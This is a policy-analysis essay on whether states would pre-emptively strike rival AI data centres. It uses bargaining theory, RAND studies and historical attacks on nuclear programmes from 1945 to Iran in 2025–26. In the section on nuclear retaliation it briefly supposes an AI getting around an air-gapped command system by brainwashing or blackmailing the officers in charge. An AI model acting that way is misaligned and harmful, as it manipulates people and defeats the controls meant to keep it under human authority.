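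Delaying a rival's cluster is worth more to a state that can use the time to catch up. If a two-year delay were enough, the shift in power might never happen, and the strike would have achieved almost as much as stopping the cluster permanently. A state far behind would only postpone the shift, although it may be more frightened. The strike could also backfire by persuading the cluster's owner to hide its replacement or to turn a commercial project into a military one.

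*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest, the two countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other no matter what the other does, so both choose sabotage. The rivalry becomes less stable when the game includes sudden "wonder weapons" or the option of a pre-emptive strike, but shared dangers, such as the spread of AI to dangerous users or the loss of control over it, can make cooperation possible. These results depend heavily on the payoffs the modeller chooses, but they show that easy sabotage can leave both countries worse off.

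Powell finds that pre-emptive war follows the same logic as preventive war. If striking first brings a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating shifts power to its opponent by giving it the chance to strike. Fearon doubts that this often causes wars by itself. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, but even they did not reason that one side would always want to attack. They had also been at peace until then with the same weapons. Fearon thinks a first-strike advantage is more likely to make other disputes harder to settle.

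### When the rival can watch the build-up

In the calculations above, the rising state grows stronger whatever its rival does. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment, which a state can choose not to make. They show that peace holds if the rival can see that choice perfectly, because the state knows that its rival would attack before the investment paid off. The state therefore does not invest, and the rival has no reason to attack.

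Secrecy weakens this restraint. A state that expects to finish unseen may be tempted to build and then present its rival with the result. Knowing this, the rival may attack on suspicion alone, and so may attack a state that was building nothing. Suppose a strike would do the attacker 0.1 units of harm but spare it 0.4 units if a secret project exists. Striking is then worthwhile on average whenever the chance that the project exists is above one in four. If a government struck every time the chance was just above that, nearly three in four of its strikes would be mistakes. If strikes did the attacker less harm or were more effective, the government would need even less evidence to act.

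This result seems to favour building clusters in the open, but only if the rival can credibly threaten to attack. Companies have built enormous clusters in plain view, so the threat has evidently not deterred them. They may not believe a rival would attack, or they may think no rival sees their sites as a large shift in power. In either case, the deterrence that Debs and Monteiro describe probably does little to explain why no one has attacked these sites.

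Companies also answer to customers and investors more than to foreign governments. AI's growth therefore looks partly like a military build-up, which a government can halt, and partly like ordinary economic growth, which it can't easily halt. A rival may not care about the distinction. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers viewed AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed the best human players of the board game Go. The military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

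The threat of attack also works only if the builder can tell when to stop. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that AI development has no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack.

### Whether more clarity would help

Two states can alarm each other even when neither wants to attack. What one state does to protect itself often makes others less safe, and they respond in kind. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. The best-known account is by Robert Jervis. According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, he thought the dilemma's severity depended on whether attack is easier than defence and whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

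It is very hard to tell whether a compute cluster is meant for defence or attack. A country can use the same chips to look for weaknesses to repair in its own networks or to exploit in a rival's. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observe that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. Inspecting a cluster would therefore mean intruding on a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones.

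Kreps thinks the uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than AGI's arrival, and her worry about it rests on Jervis's idea. She points to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would prefer AI to develop faster and more openly.

Her argument is persuasive about wars that begin with bad information, but it does not solve the commitment problem, which can arise even when both sides know everything. Fearon notes that preventive war happens partly because the two states agree about how power is changing. Powell's account of the 1930s shows how greater certainty can bring war closer. In 1938 British officials were unsure how far Hitler would go, and Britain and France kept making concessions. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain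 grew more confident that it faced an opponent whose demands it was unwilling to meet. An open AI project might calm a rival whose fears were exaggerated, but it would alarm one that had underestimated the danger.

Kreps's case for acceleration is harder to accept than her case for openness. Faster development would shorten the uncertain period, but it would also fit the same shift in power into fewer years, which makes preventive attack more likely. She admits that a state that discloses its progress may end up at a disadvantage if its rival does not, and she thinks China might prefer secrecy. She suggests that states could instead open up gradually, through steps that others can verify.

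### When openness helps an attacker

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom agree to limit arms because the monitoring needed to catch cheating also reveals military information. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. If no level of access can reassure one side without endangering the other, the two sides cannot make a deal. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses. The great powers still limited the building of capital ships, the largest warships, because they could monitor this through espionage.

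Technology does not necessarily ease this conflict. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) considers small satellites and AI, which could help states check that others are keeping an agreement but could also give them a military advantage. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* says that some arms agreements depended partly on both sides accepting parity. States have no comparable reason for restraint in a race that might end in a lasting monopoly.

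Allowing inspectors into a large cluster creates a much sharper conflict between reassuring a rival and protecting the site than publishing its size does. Publishing the size reveals little that satellites have not already shown. Inspectors could learn details about backup power, network connections and guards that would help a saboteur. They might also learn what the chips were doing, which is the information most likely to calm a rival.

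Openness removes a motive for attack if it shows the rival that the shift in power will be small or slow, or that the builder is using the chips for ordinary business. It can also help if the rival discovers a dangerous project early enough to press for a halt, but only if the builder can stop and trusts the rival not to attack afterward. Openness adds to the motive if it confirms that a large and rapid shift is coming, because the builder still can't guarantee how it will use its power later. It also adds to the motive if it makes the site easier to attack without revealing anything reassuring.

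Rivals can see most large clusters only from the outside, so a secret project inside one is still the kind of hidden investment that Debs and Monteiro warn about. A rival could attack merely because it suspects such a project exists.

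## Whether leaders would see an AI lead as decisive

A government looking at a rival's cluster has to guess what the finished AI could do, how soon that would matter and how long the lead would last. The second and third premises, that the government sees the cluster as a bid for decisive advantage and that it believes the danger is real, depend on that guess.

### What a worried government would weigh

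Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash at RAND, an American research institute, studied how leaders might judge a rival's lead in AI. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders: the kind of shift in power a state expects, how well each preventive strategy would work, what the state would lose by using it, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable anyway.

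An expected shift in power can vary in size, speed and duration, and small gains give nobody a reason to fight. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and AI makes one grow at 4% a year while the other stays at 2%. After ten years the faster one's economy is about a fifth larger, and rivals have often tolerated bigger gaps than that. If AI raised its growth to 30% a year instead, its economy would be about eleven times the size of the other's.

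If AI takes decades to spread through factories and armies, a country that is behind has time to buy it, copy it or build its own. Clark adds that AI able to improve itself could upset the military balance too fast for that. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But cabinets also listen to the officials who buy ships and aircraft, who know how long new equipment takes to arrive.

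A lead also has to last to be decisive. Katzke and Futerman concede that a state might gain its advantage by spreading AGI through its economy, and that developing it first might matter less. A country that finished second could then gain more by adopting the technology faster. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes the race as a game in which the first country to develop AGI receives a payoff A, and the other receives B from adopting it afterwards. A rival should have more to fear when the gap between A and B is larger. If China could get most of the benefits of an American breakthrough within a year or two, B would be close to A, and a war to prevent the breakthrough would make little sense.

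In that game, each country chooses only whether to speed up its own work, and a large first-mover advantage leads both to do so. A leader who becomes convinced that AGI would be decisive therefore has more reason both to race and to attack, and that belief alone doesn't determine which reason will outweigh the other.

How well an attack would work and what it would cost depend mostly on the method and on whether the builder relies on a few irreplaceable sites.

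The last variable is political. A rival's lead is threatening only if a state expects either to fight that rival or to face demands it could not accept once the rival is stronger. Britain and Japan may fall far behind the United States in AI, but nobody expects them to attack a cluster in Memphis. British leaders could therefore see an American cluster as a supplier's facility while Chinese leaders see the same cluster as a threat. Worsening relations over Taiwan could also make a cluster more dangerous to its owner, even if the owner added no chips.

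Burdette and Demelash think preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. That is a lot for leaders to believe at once. After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms.

### The temptation for the country in front

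Burdette and Demelash found that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, whereas most of the concern in the literature is about the state that is behind. Another version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies the same finding to preventive attacks, which can include action short of war.

There are good reasons to expect a state that already has AGI to be more willing to attack a rival's project than a state that is behind. Its leaders have seen what AGI can do, so they need much less persuading that a rival's version would matter, whereas the leaders of a state that is behind have to act on a forecast before anyone has seen AGI work. It may also be able to attack more easily or with less risk, if AGI has given it better hackers or better defences against retaliation. And it has more to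 lose, because a rival would end its dominance just by catching up.

A leader may still decide that staying ahead is safer than attacking. The United States held a nuclear monopoly for four years after 1945 and let it lapse without bombing the Soviet programme. But if the finding is right, the cluster in most danger could be the second one capable of producing AGI. Given how far ahead American sites are, that cluster might well be Chinese. A RAND typology of preventive actions, summarized in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, covers both what a state would do if it were about to lose the race and what it would do if it had won and then faced challengers.

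### Whether AI could cancel nuclear retaliation

China, Russia and the United States can each destroy the others' cities even after suffering a nuclear attack, an ability strategists call a secure second strike. An AI lead would be decisive against these countries only if it took that ability away. James Fearon, the political scientist behind the bargaining theory of war, argues in a 2025 chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that an AI lead would not do this. He uses "AGI" for everything from current models to superintelligence, so his argument also covers systems far more capable than today's.

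A state might first try to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack. Fearon objects that an enormous number of things would have to go right at once, in an operation that nobody can rehearse. The operators of a national air traffic system, which is also complex, can learn from experience, but an AI planning a disarming strike would have to rely on simulations full of assumptions about things it could not observe. Its owner would have trouble telling whether its forecasts were better than a general's. The defender can make the problem harder by using decoys or choosing its moves at random. If a general picks a route by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligence can't know the route before the order goes out.

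Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose the attacker must destroy 100 submarines, launchers and other targets, and has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying them all is only about 37%. At 99.9% each, it rises to about 90%. Even then, there is about a 10% chance that the defender can hit back, and few presidents would accept that risk in a dispute over data centres.

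A perfect missile defence would be another way to escape nuclear deterrence. Fearon is not sure that physics and engineering allow one, partly because its owner could never test so many pieces of hardware and software together at full scale. Even if it worked, a frightened government could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities and hide them there, just as smugglers bring huge volumes of drugs across well-guarded borders. This is a good answer to the claim that AI would end nuclear deterrence, but a grim one, because a government that discovered a foreign bomb in one of its ports would face a worse crisis than any data centre could cause.

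Hackers might instead disable or take over the systems through which leaders give nuclear orders. Fearon proposes to "air gap" those systems, cutting them off completely from outside networks. That protects a bunker better than a submarine, which receives its orders by radio and so also depends on codes. He says he doesn't know what anyone could do about an AI that got around the air gap by brainwashing or blackmailing the officers in charge. He adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems in a world with such an AI.

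Fearon's broader complaint is that if writers may assume AI has any power that physics allows, no defence will ever be enough, and the only rational policy is to destroy all advanced AI work everywhere at once. Racing would make no sense either, because nobody could trust their own government with such powers. Fearon therefore prefers to ask what even a superintelligence would struggle to do.

Fearon argues only that AI won't let a state seize much territory from a nuclear power or coerce it over its most vital interests. An AI lead might still help a country win a naval battle, dominate an industry or get better terms in a trade dispute. Fearon also expects AGI to make it easier for small groups to build biological weapons and to spread distrust within societies. China could reasonably resent an American lead, but these losses would hardly justify a war with a nuclear power.

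The argument is also stronger for the long run than for the next few years. Fearon accepts that AGI might weaken retaliatory forces as states deploy them today, and that the arms race to restore them would carry risks. In a paper on AI and international security, OpenAI gives an example of how fast this might happen. If AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster by 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress at the old pace by 2040, while navies were still putting into service submarines designed with slower progress in mind. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and better sensors would still have to find every submarine. But a navy that takes decades to replace its submarines could struggle to keep up.

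Smaller nuclear powers have less protection than people in this debate usually assume, because an attacker has fewer weapons to find. States without nuclear weapons have none of the protection Fearon describes, so they have more reason to fear an AI lead, though they can usually do less about it.

### Fears that need not be justified

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND who wrote another chapter in the collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whatever it can really do. His colleagues' introduction applies this to Fearon, noting that a government could attack because it feared its rival was about to manage a disarming strike, even if such a strike were technically impossible. Brundage warns in his chapter that such a government might feel an "imperative to strike first".

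This fear is particularly dangerous because a state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent next year still has it this year. Its threats therefore carry the most weight just before the expected loss. If its leaders also believed the loss would be permanent, they would see waiting for better evidence as risking their ability to respond.

AI makes mistaken beliefs of this kind more likely. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that researchers' own assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. The two sides could therefore disagree about who was ahead, and both might expect to win a war. A weaker state might also hand some launch decisions to machines to make sure it could retaliate, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. This would create a risk of unintended launch.

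Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, among others, think AI might locate submarines and mobile launchers or make a missile shield workable. They think rivals would act before finding out whether it could. Rendall and colleagues do not endorse the technical claim, but they doubt that anyone can rule it out. They cite the suggestion that people speculating about how a superintelligence might disarm them could be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

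This comparison is a fair warning against confidence but a poor basis for policy, because it would support any fear equally well. Fearon seems right that such fears do not justify an attack, but a leader who could not refute them during a crisis might order one anyway. It therefore matters in practice how many leaders hold these fears, and how strongly.

### What officials and their advisers believe

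A RAND exercise called Two Moonshots offers some evidence from the American side. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the game. Under a simulated national security adviser, participants discussed options their staffs had prepared and recommended one to the president. They first received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American company asked for government support because it had crossed a threshold it claimed was AGI.

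Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required officials to bypass the government's usual procedures. Participants' views on this advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

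The exercise deserves more weight on this question than the war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, because participants had to decide whether to believe the technical claims. They argued about how soon AGI could arrive and whether its advantages would last, and they wanted the government to be able to assess these questions quickly. Many of their proposals were peaceful. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they discussed giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Still, the participants didn't have to live with the consequences of their advice. They were also advising an American president about a Chinese project, so the exercise offers little guidance on how Chinese officials would respond to an American one.

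American specialists publicly disagree about whether an AI lead would be decisive. The Washington Times (2025) reported in March that RAND's Jim Mitre had told senators that AGI might bring a sudden and decisive "wonder weapon". Fearon's chapter responds directly to a paper Mitre co-wrote, and concludes that this danger isn't likely enough to justify intensive arms racing or pre-emptive attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to prepare to survive the arrival of AGI, whoever gets there first, and to keep its options open. A Chinese analyst following this debate could find good support for either alarm or calm.

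Less is known about what leaders in Beijing believe. In 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to what translators render as "artificial general intelligence", though the Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mainly about adoption. It aims for use of new kinds of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A month earlier, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed an international organization for cooperation on AI.

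These statements fit a government that wants AI to spread through its economy and fears being shut out of the technology. They contain little sign that it expects one laboratory to suddenly become dominant. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But public plans are weak evidence of private fears, and a government worried about American superintelligence would have good reasons to keep quiet about it.

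Some American work on deterrence assumes those fears. When Oscar Delaney of IAPS sets out the argument for deterrence, he starts from the premise that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. That is plausible for a Chinese leader who is already convinced that superintelligence is possible, but the public record does not show that China's leaders are convinced.

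Clark warns that advisers who persuade government leaders that advanced AI will transform the world may also make preventive attacks more likely. Keeping leaders ignorant is not a good solution, since they would then learn about the technology in a crisis. But when strategists describe AGI as a war-winning weapon, foreign governments will probably read their work too.

### What would make a cluster look like a bid for dominance

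Participants in Two Moonshots started worrying when they learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese leadership had decided to pursue AGI and wanted it within a year. They did not need photographs of an enormous building to become alarmed. A real government would probably react in a similar way.

Private ownership offers rival governments some reassurance, but less than an American executive might expect. A company has customers, competitors and shareholders, and usually wants to sell what it makes. A rival that can buy access to a model may expect to share in its benefits. That reassurance would disappear if the company kept its best models for itself and the armed forces, even if it still owned the cluster. Chinese military researchers already treated Google DeepMind's work on Go as part of American state power, so private ownership alone is unlikely to reassure Chinese leaders.

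Military ties would probably be stronger evidence of a cluster's purpose if they were exclusive. Armies buy ordinary software and cloud services, so a defence contract worth a small share of a cluster's revenue shows little about its main purpose. Observers would have more reason to worry if soldiers guarded the site, the owner turned away commercial customers and the government classified the results. But all of these steps could also be sensible protection against theft, so a government that secured its best laboratory against spies might make it look more like a weapons project while also reducing what outsiders could learn about it.

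A rival can use official statements to interpret ambiguous signs, such as new guard posts at a cluster. If a president has promised to win a lasting monopoly on AI, foreign analysts may see each new post as confirmation of that aim. An offer from the same government to share the benefits would give them at least one other explanation, but such offers are easy to make, and a rival may ignore them unless access follows.

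### A discovery that no satellite could show

A possible advantage could also become known without any change in a building. For example, an American AI company testing an unreleased model might find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It might tell the American government first, then announce the discovery without naming the algorithms or publishing its methods.

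Foreign analysts watching the company's sites would have seen nothing unusual. Without a source inside the company, they would learn of the discovery only when it was announced, and they could not tell from the announcement what else the model had found.

Such a discovery would be much closer to the advantage strategists fear than a large compute cluster. A country that could secretly read or forge its rivals' messages would gain a great deal, and might be able to break the codes that some military communications depend on. A foreign government that didn't know which algorithms had the flaw would have to ask whether its own nuclear command systems used them, and how long American officials had known.

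By Burdette and Demelash's variables, though, the discovery would be a weak reason to attack. It would be sudden, but its value would be uncertain, and much of it would fade as networks replaced the flawed algorithms. Another company with a similar model might also find the same weaknesses. Nor would an exploitable flaw necessarily amount to a decisive weapon. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations, although he expects AI to change some of the conditions that have limited them.

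The rival's best response would be to replace its own vulnerable codes. This would be cheaper than attacking the company's data centre and would remove the danger more reliably, since the company's researchers would still know what the model had found after an attack. Even so, the episode could make leaders in Beijing and Moscow more likely to believe later claims about AI. Those who had dismissed superintelligence as science fiction would have seen AI find a security weakness that human experts had missed, and a private American company report it to the US government first.

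## When states attacked nuclear programmes and when they held back

No government has yet bombed a data centre to keep a rival from building advanced AI, so the nearest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries that had no nuclear weapons. He also lists plans that were never carried out, and leaving these out would make states seem readier to attack than they are. In the 1980s Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a strike on Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant, but India called it off at the last minute. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant and got no encouragement.

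### The Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1954

American military leaders knew after 1945 that their monopoly on the atomic bomb would not last. According to the historian Gian Gentile, many of them came to think the country should strike first if an enemy seemed about to threaten it with strategic air attack. Striking first offended a strong American ideal, so they tended to argue for it cryptically. When the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, openly called for a war to secure peace in August 1950, the government quickly disowned his words.

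Historians disagree about how serious this talk was. Marc Trachtenberg, who called the American nuclear lead a "wasting asset", thinks the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger than many scholars believe, according to a roundtable on his work by H-Diplo/ISSF, a network of diplomatic historians. Good evidence supports his view. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a private memo whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the most favourable moment, but his government formally rejected preventive war the next year.

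While the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to press Moscow to accept international control of atomic energy, and to threaten war if it refused. He expected the threat to work, though he accepted that the West might have to carry it out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, writing about AI, say he proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, but his proposal was closer to an ultimatum than a surprise attack.

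Principle probably played some part in the American decision not to attack, but the practical obstacles were enormous. The United States had no regular way to photograph the Soviet interior until U-2 spy planes began flying over it in 1956. In mid-1949 the CIA still thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in 1953. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that August, and by the time Washington learned of it, from radioactive dust collected by an aircraft, it had unknowingly missed its last chance to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb.

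The United States also could not have kept a war with the Soviet Union small. A military committee reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could have responded by invading Western Europe, so American leaders were choosing between peace and another world war. A government that can hit a single building from a thousand kilometres away has an option those leaders lacked, and may be more tempted to attack.

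### China's programme, 1963 and 1964

By 1963 the United States had satellites as well as spy planes, and President Kennedy could consider attacking China's nuclear facilities alone. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show how far his government went. William Foster, who ran the arms control agency, remembered Kennedy thinking aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the facilities. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, mentioned an "accidental drop" on them in his diary entry for a White House meeting in June 1963. *The possibility of an accidental drop on Chinese nuclear facilities* (National Security Archive, 2014) shows that editors cut that passage from the official published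 record.

American analysts had good photographs of China's nuclear sites but misread them. Taiwanese pilots flew U-2s over the mainland, satellites covered places the planes could not reach, and the pictures showed large plants at Baotou and Lanzhou. Every other nuclear power had built its first bomb with plutonium, so the analysts assumed that China would too. They therefore mistook the fuel plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. They also thought the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was behind schedule, when it had already produced weapons-grade uranium in January 1964. In August 1964 satellite pictures showed a test tower at Lop Nur, in the western desert, but the analysts did not expect a test before the end of the year. China exploded a uranium bomb on 16 October.

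The military options against China's nuclear programme looked poor. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon a list of them, from sabotage and blockade to an attack with a tactical nuclear weapon. Even the hawkish General Curtis LeMay wrote in the covering memo that overt force was "unrealistic", because China might retaliate and the conflict might spread, unless the Soviet Union joined in or at least approved. In December the chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

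Kennedy also discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou without being shot down, and said he did not want a repeat of the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba two years earlier.

Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, changed the argument by asking what a Chinese bomb would do. He concluded that it would not alter the military balance in Asia for the foreseeable future, since American forces could reach China and Chinese forces could not reach America, and that China's leaders would probably stay cautious. In a second study, finished in April 1964, he estimated that an attack would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years, after which China would rebuild, probably underground and behind better air defences. He also warned that the Americans might not know of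 every target, and that China might hit back at Taiwan or at American bases in East Asia.

On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that letting China test a bomb was better than "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open an attack if war broke out for other reasons, and proposed one more approach to Moscow. Johnson approved their recommendations the same day. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, assumed China would get the bomb and was not interested, just as Soviet leaders had not been in 1963.

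The president had several reasons to hold back, including an election in seven weeks and his wish to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. Burr and Richelson do not think anyone can say how much the election mattered. But the planner's studies had by then reached the secretary of state, who sent the president a summary. The studies had weakened the main reason for risking an attack. Of the five premises set out at the start, officials still believed that they could see the programme, but fewer believed that the danger would be decisive.

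American officials were mistaken about Baotou. A successful commando raid there would have left Lanzhou, the source of the bomb's uranium, untouched. The United States would have risked war with China, and China might still have tested a bomb on schedule.

### Soviet threats against China, 1969

The Soviet Union had refused to join an attack on China's programme, but five years later it considered attacking the programme itself. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border from March 1969. The Hoover Institution writes that Moscow was "seriously considering a nuclear strike". In documents that the National Security Archive published in 2001, American officials speculate about Soviet attacks on China's nuclear weapons facilities. Moscow knew the programme unusually well because Soviet engineers had helped China with parts of it before the alliance collapsed.

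By 1969 China had tested a hydrogen bomb. A Soviet strike could shrink China's arsenal but was too late to prevent it from having one, and a single surviving weapon might have reached a Soviet city. Soviet officials sounded out other governments about an attack. When China's leaders learned of this, they put their nuclear forces on full alert, the only time they have ever done so. By October they had left the capital, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023). The Soviet and Chinese premiers had made contact in September, after the death of the Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh, and border talks opened in October.

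Moscow may have been bluffing, or it may have decided that the risk was too great. Either way, the threat helped persuade China to negotiate. It also frightened the Chinese government into preparing its handful of nuclear weapons for use, and a false alarm that autumn could have been catastrophic.

### Osirak and al-Kibar

Israel had a much easier target in Iraq. France had supplied the Osirak research reactor, near Baghdad, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected it, so its location and purpose were documented. Iraq had also been at war with Iran since September 1980, which left it little capacity to fight Israel. Iranian jets had already bombed the reactor once, causing minor damage.

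Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, thought that Saddam Hussein would have used Iraq's Osirak reactor to make "three, four, five bombs". He also believed Israel had to act before the reactor was running. Bombing it after that, he said, would have spread radiation over Baghdad, and no Israeli government could have done that. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The UN Security Council condemned the attack, and the United States briefly held back a delivery of fighter jets. These consequences were minor compared with what Begin considered a threat of annihilation.

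The danger was less immediate than he believed. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, draws on evidence that Iraq did not intend to use Osirak to make plutonium for weapons. Iraq wanted its engineers to gain the experience they would need if it later acquired a more suitable, uninspected reactor.

Syria was secretly building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help, inside a structure that hid its shape. Israel became sure of what it was only after obtaining photographs from inside. In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush later wrote, in a passage that Fuhrmann quotes, that the air force could have destroyed the target easily, but that bombing a sovereign country with no warning or announced justification "would create severe blowback". American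 intelligence had also found no plant for extracting plutonium from the reactor's fuel, and Syria could not have made a bomb without one.

Israel bombed the site on its own that September, before the reactor had started, then kept quiet so that Syria's president would feel less pressure to respond. He did not retaliate, Syria bulldozed the ruins, and few foreign leaders complained. Israel and the United States had looked at much the same evidence and reached opposite decisions. They differed in how much they feared a Syrian bomb and in how much harm they expected to suffer by preventing one.

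### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Iran's programme was larger, and for years its size seemed to protect it. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack less likely than press coverage implied. Iran had spread its work over many sites, might have had others that nobody knew about, and had enough skilled engineers to rebuild. The two scholars thought the best reason to expect restraint was that Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly.

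That last condition changed in 2024, when Israel and Iran exchanged missile fire directly for the first time. Israel also damaged Iran's air defences that year and badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran relied on to retaliate if Israel attacked. When Israel struck in June 2025, Iran had many more nuclear facilities than Iraq or Syria ever did, but the two countries had a history of violent conflict and Israel had less retaliation to fear.

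Inspectors gave the attackers a better view of Iran's nuclear programme than anyone had of China's. The IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. But these measurements did not settle how close Iran was to having a bomb. The head of American intelligence told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building one, while Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said in June that it could have one within months. They disagreed mainly about what Iran's leaders would decide, which inspectors could not measure.

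The United States joined the attack on 22 June, striking Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that US forces used fourteen massive earth-penetrating bombs, and that President Trump did not consult Congress. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and the fighting stopped after twelve days. American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again from early 2026, in a wider war in which Iran also hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf.

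### What predicts an attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) gathered every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear infrastructure of a country without nuclear weapons. They found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking if the two countries had a history of violent conflict with each other, if the country seeking the bomb had a highly autocratic government, or if the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged. Neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter attackers.

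FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a database of replications, records that other researchers reproduced the result for violent conflict. Using the original data and code, they got the same coefficient, 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is very unlikely to be zero, but its size is uncertain. Rerunning the same data can't show whether the list of cases was complete, and governments may still be keeping their most serious plans secret.

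In their 2012 summary, the two scholars write that states are much more likely to consider attacking a nuclear programme if it belongs to an autocracy, but usually go ahead only if they have a history of violence with the target. Most attacks took place during wars that were already under way. The scholars counted only two peacetime strikes between 1941 and 2012, on Osirak and al-Kibar.

The finding about retaliation is harder to accept at face value. Fuhrmann himself writes that the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military costs. The statistical study covers targets without nuclear weapons, whose retaliation an attacker could usually survive, and it counts cases where states seriously considered an attack along with actual attacks. Fear of retaliation may do little to stop states from considering an attack but still determine whether they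 carry it out.

The model in *Unfair fights*, a study of new nuclear programmes and preventive conflict, predicts that war is more likely when the declining state starts out much stronger than the rising one than when the two are near parity. Israel's attacks fit this prediction well, but the American decision in 1964 not to attack China's nuclear programme fits it badly, since the United States was then far stronger than China.

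### What the attacks achieved

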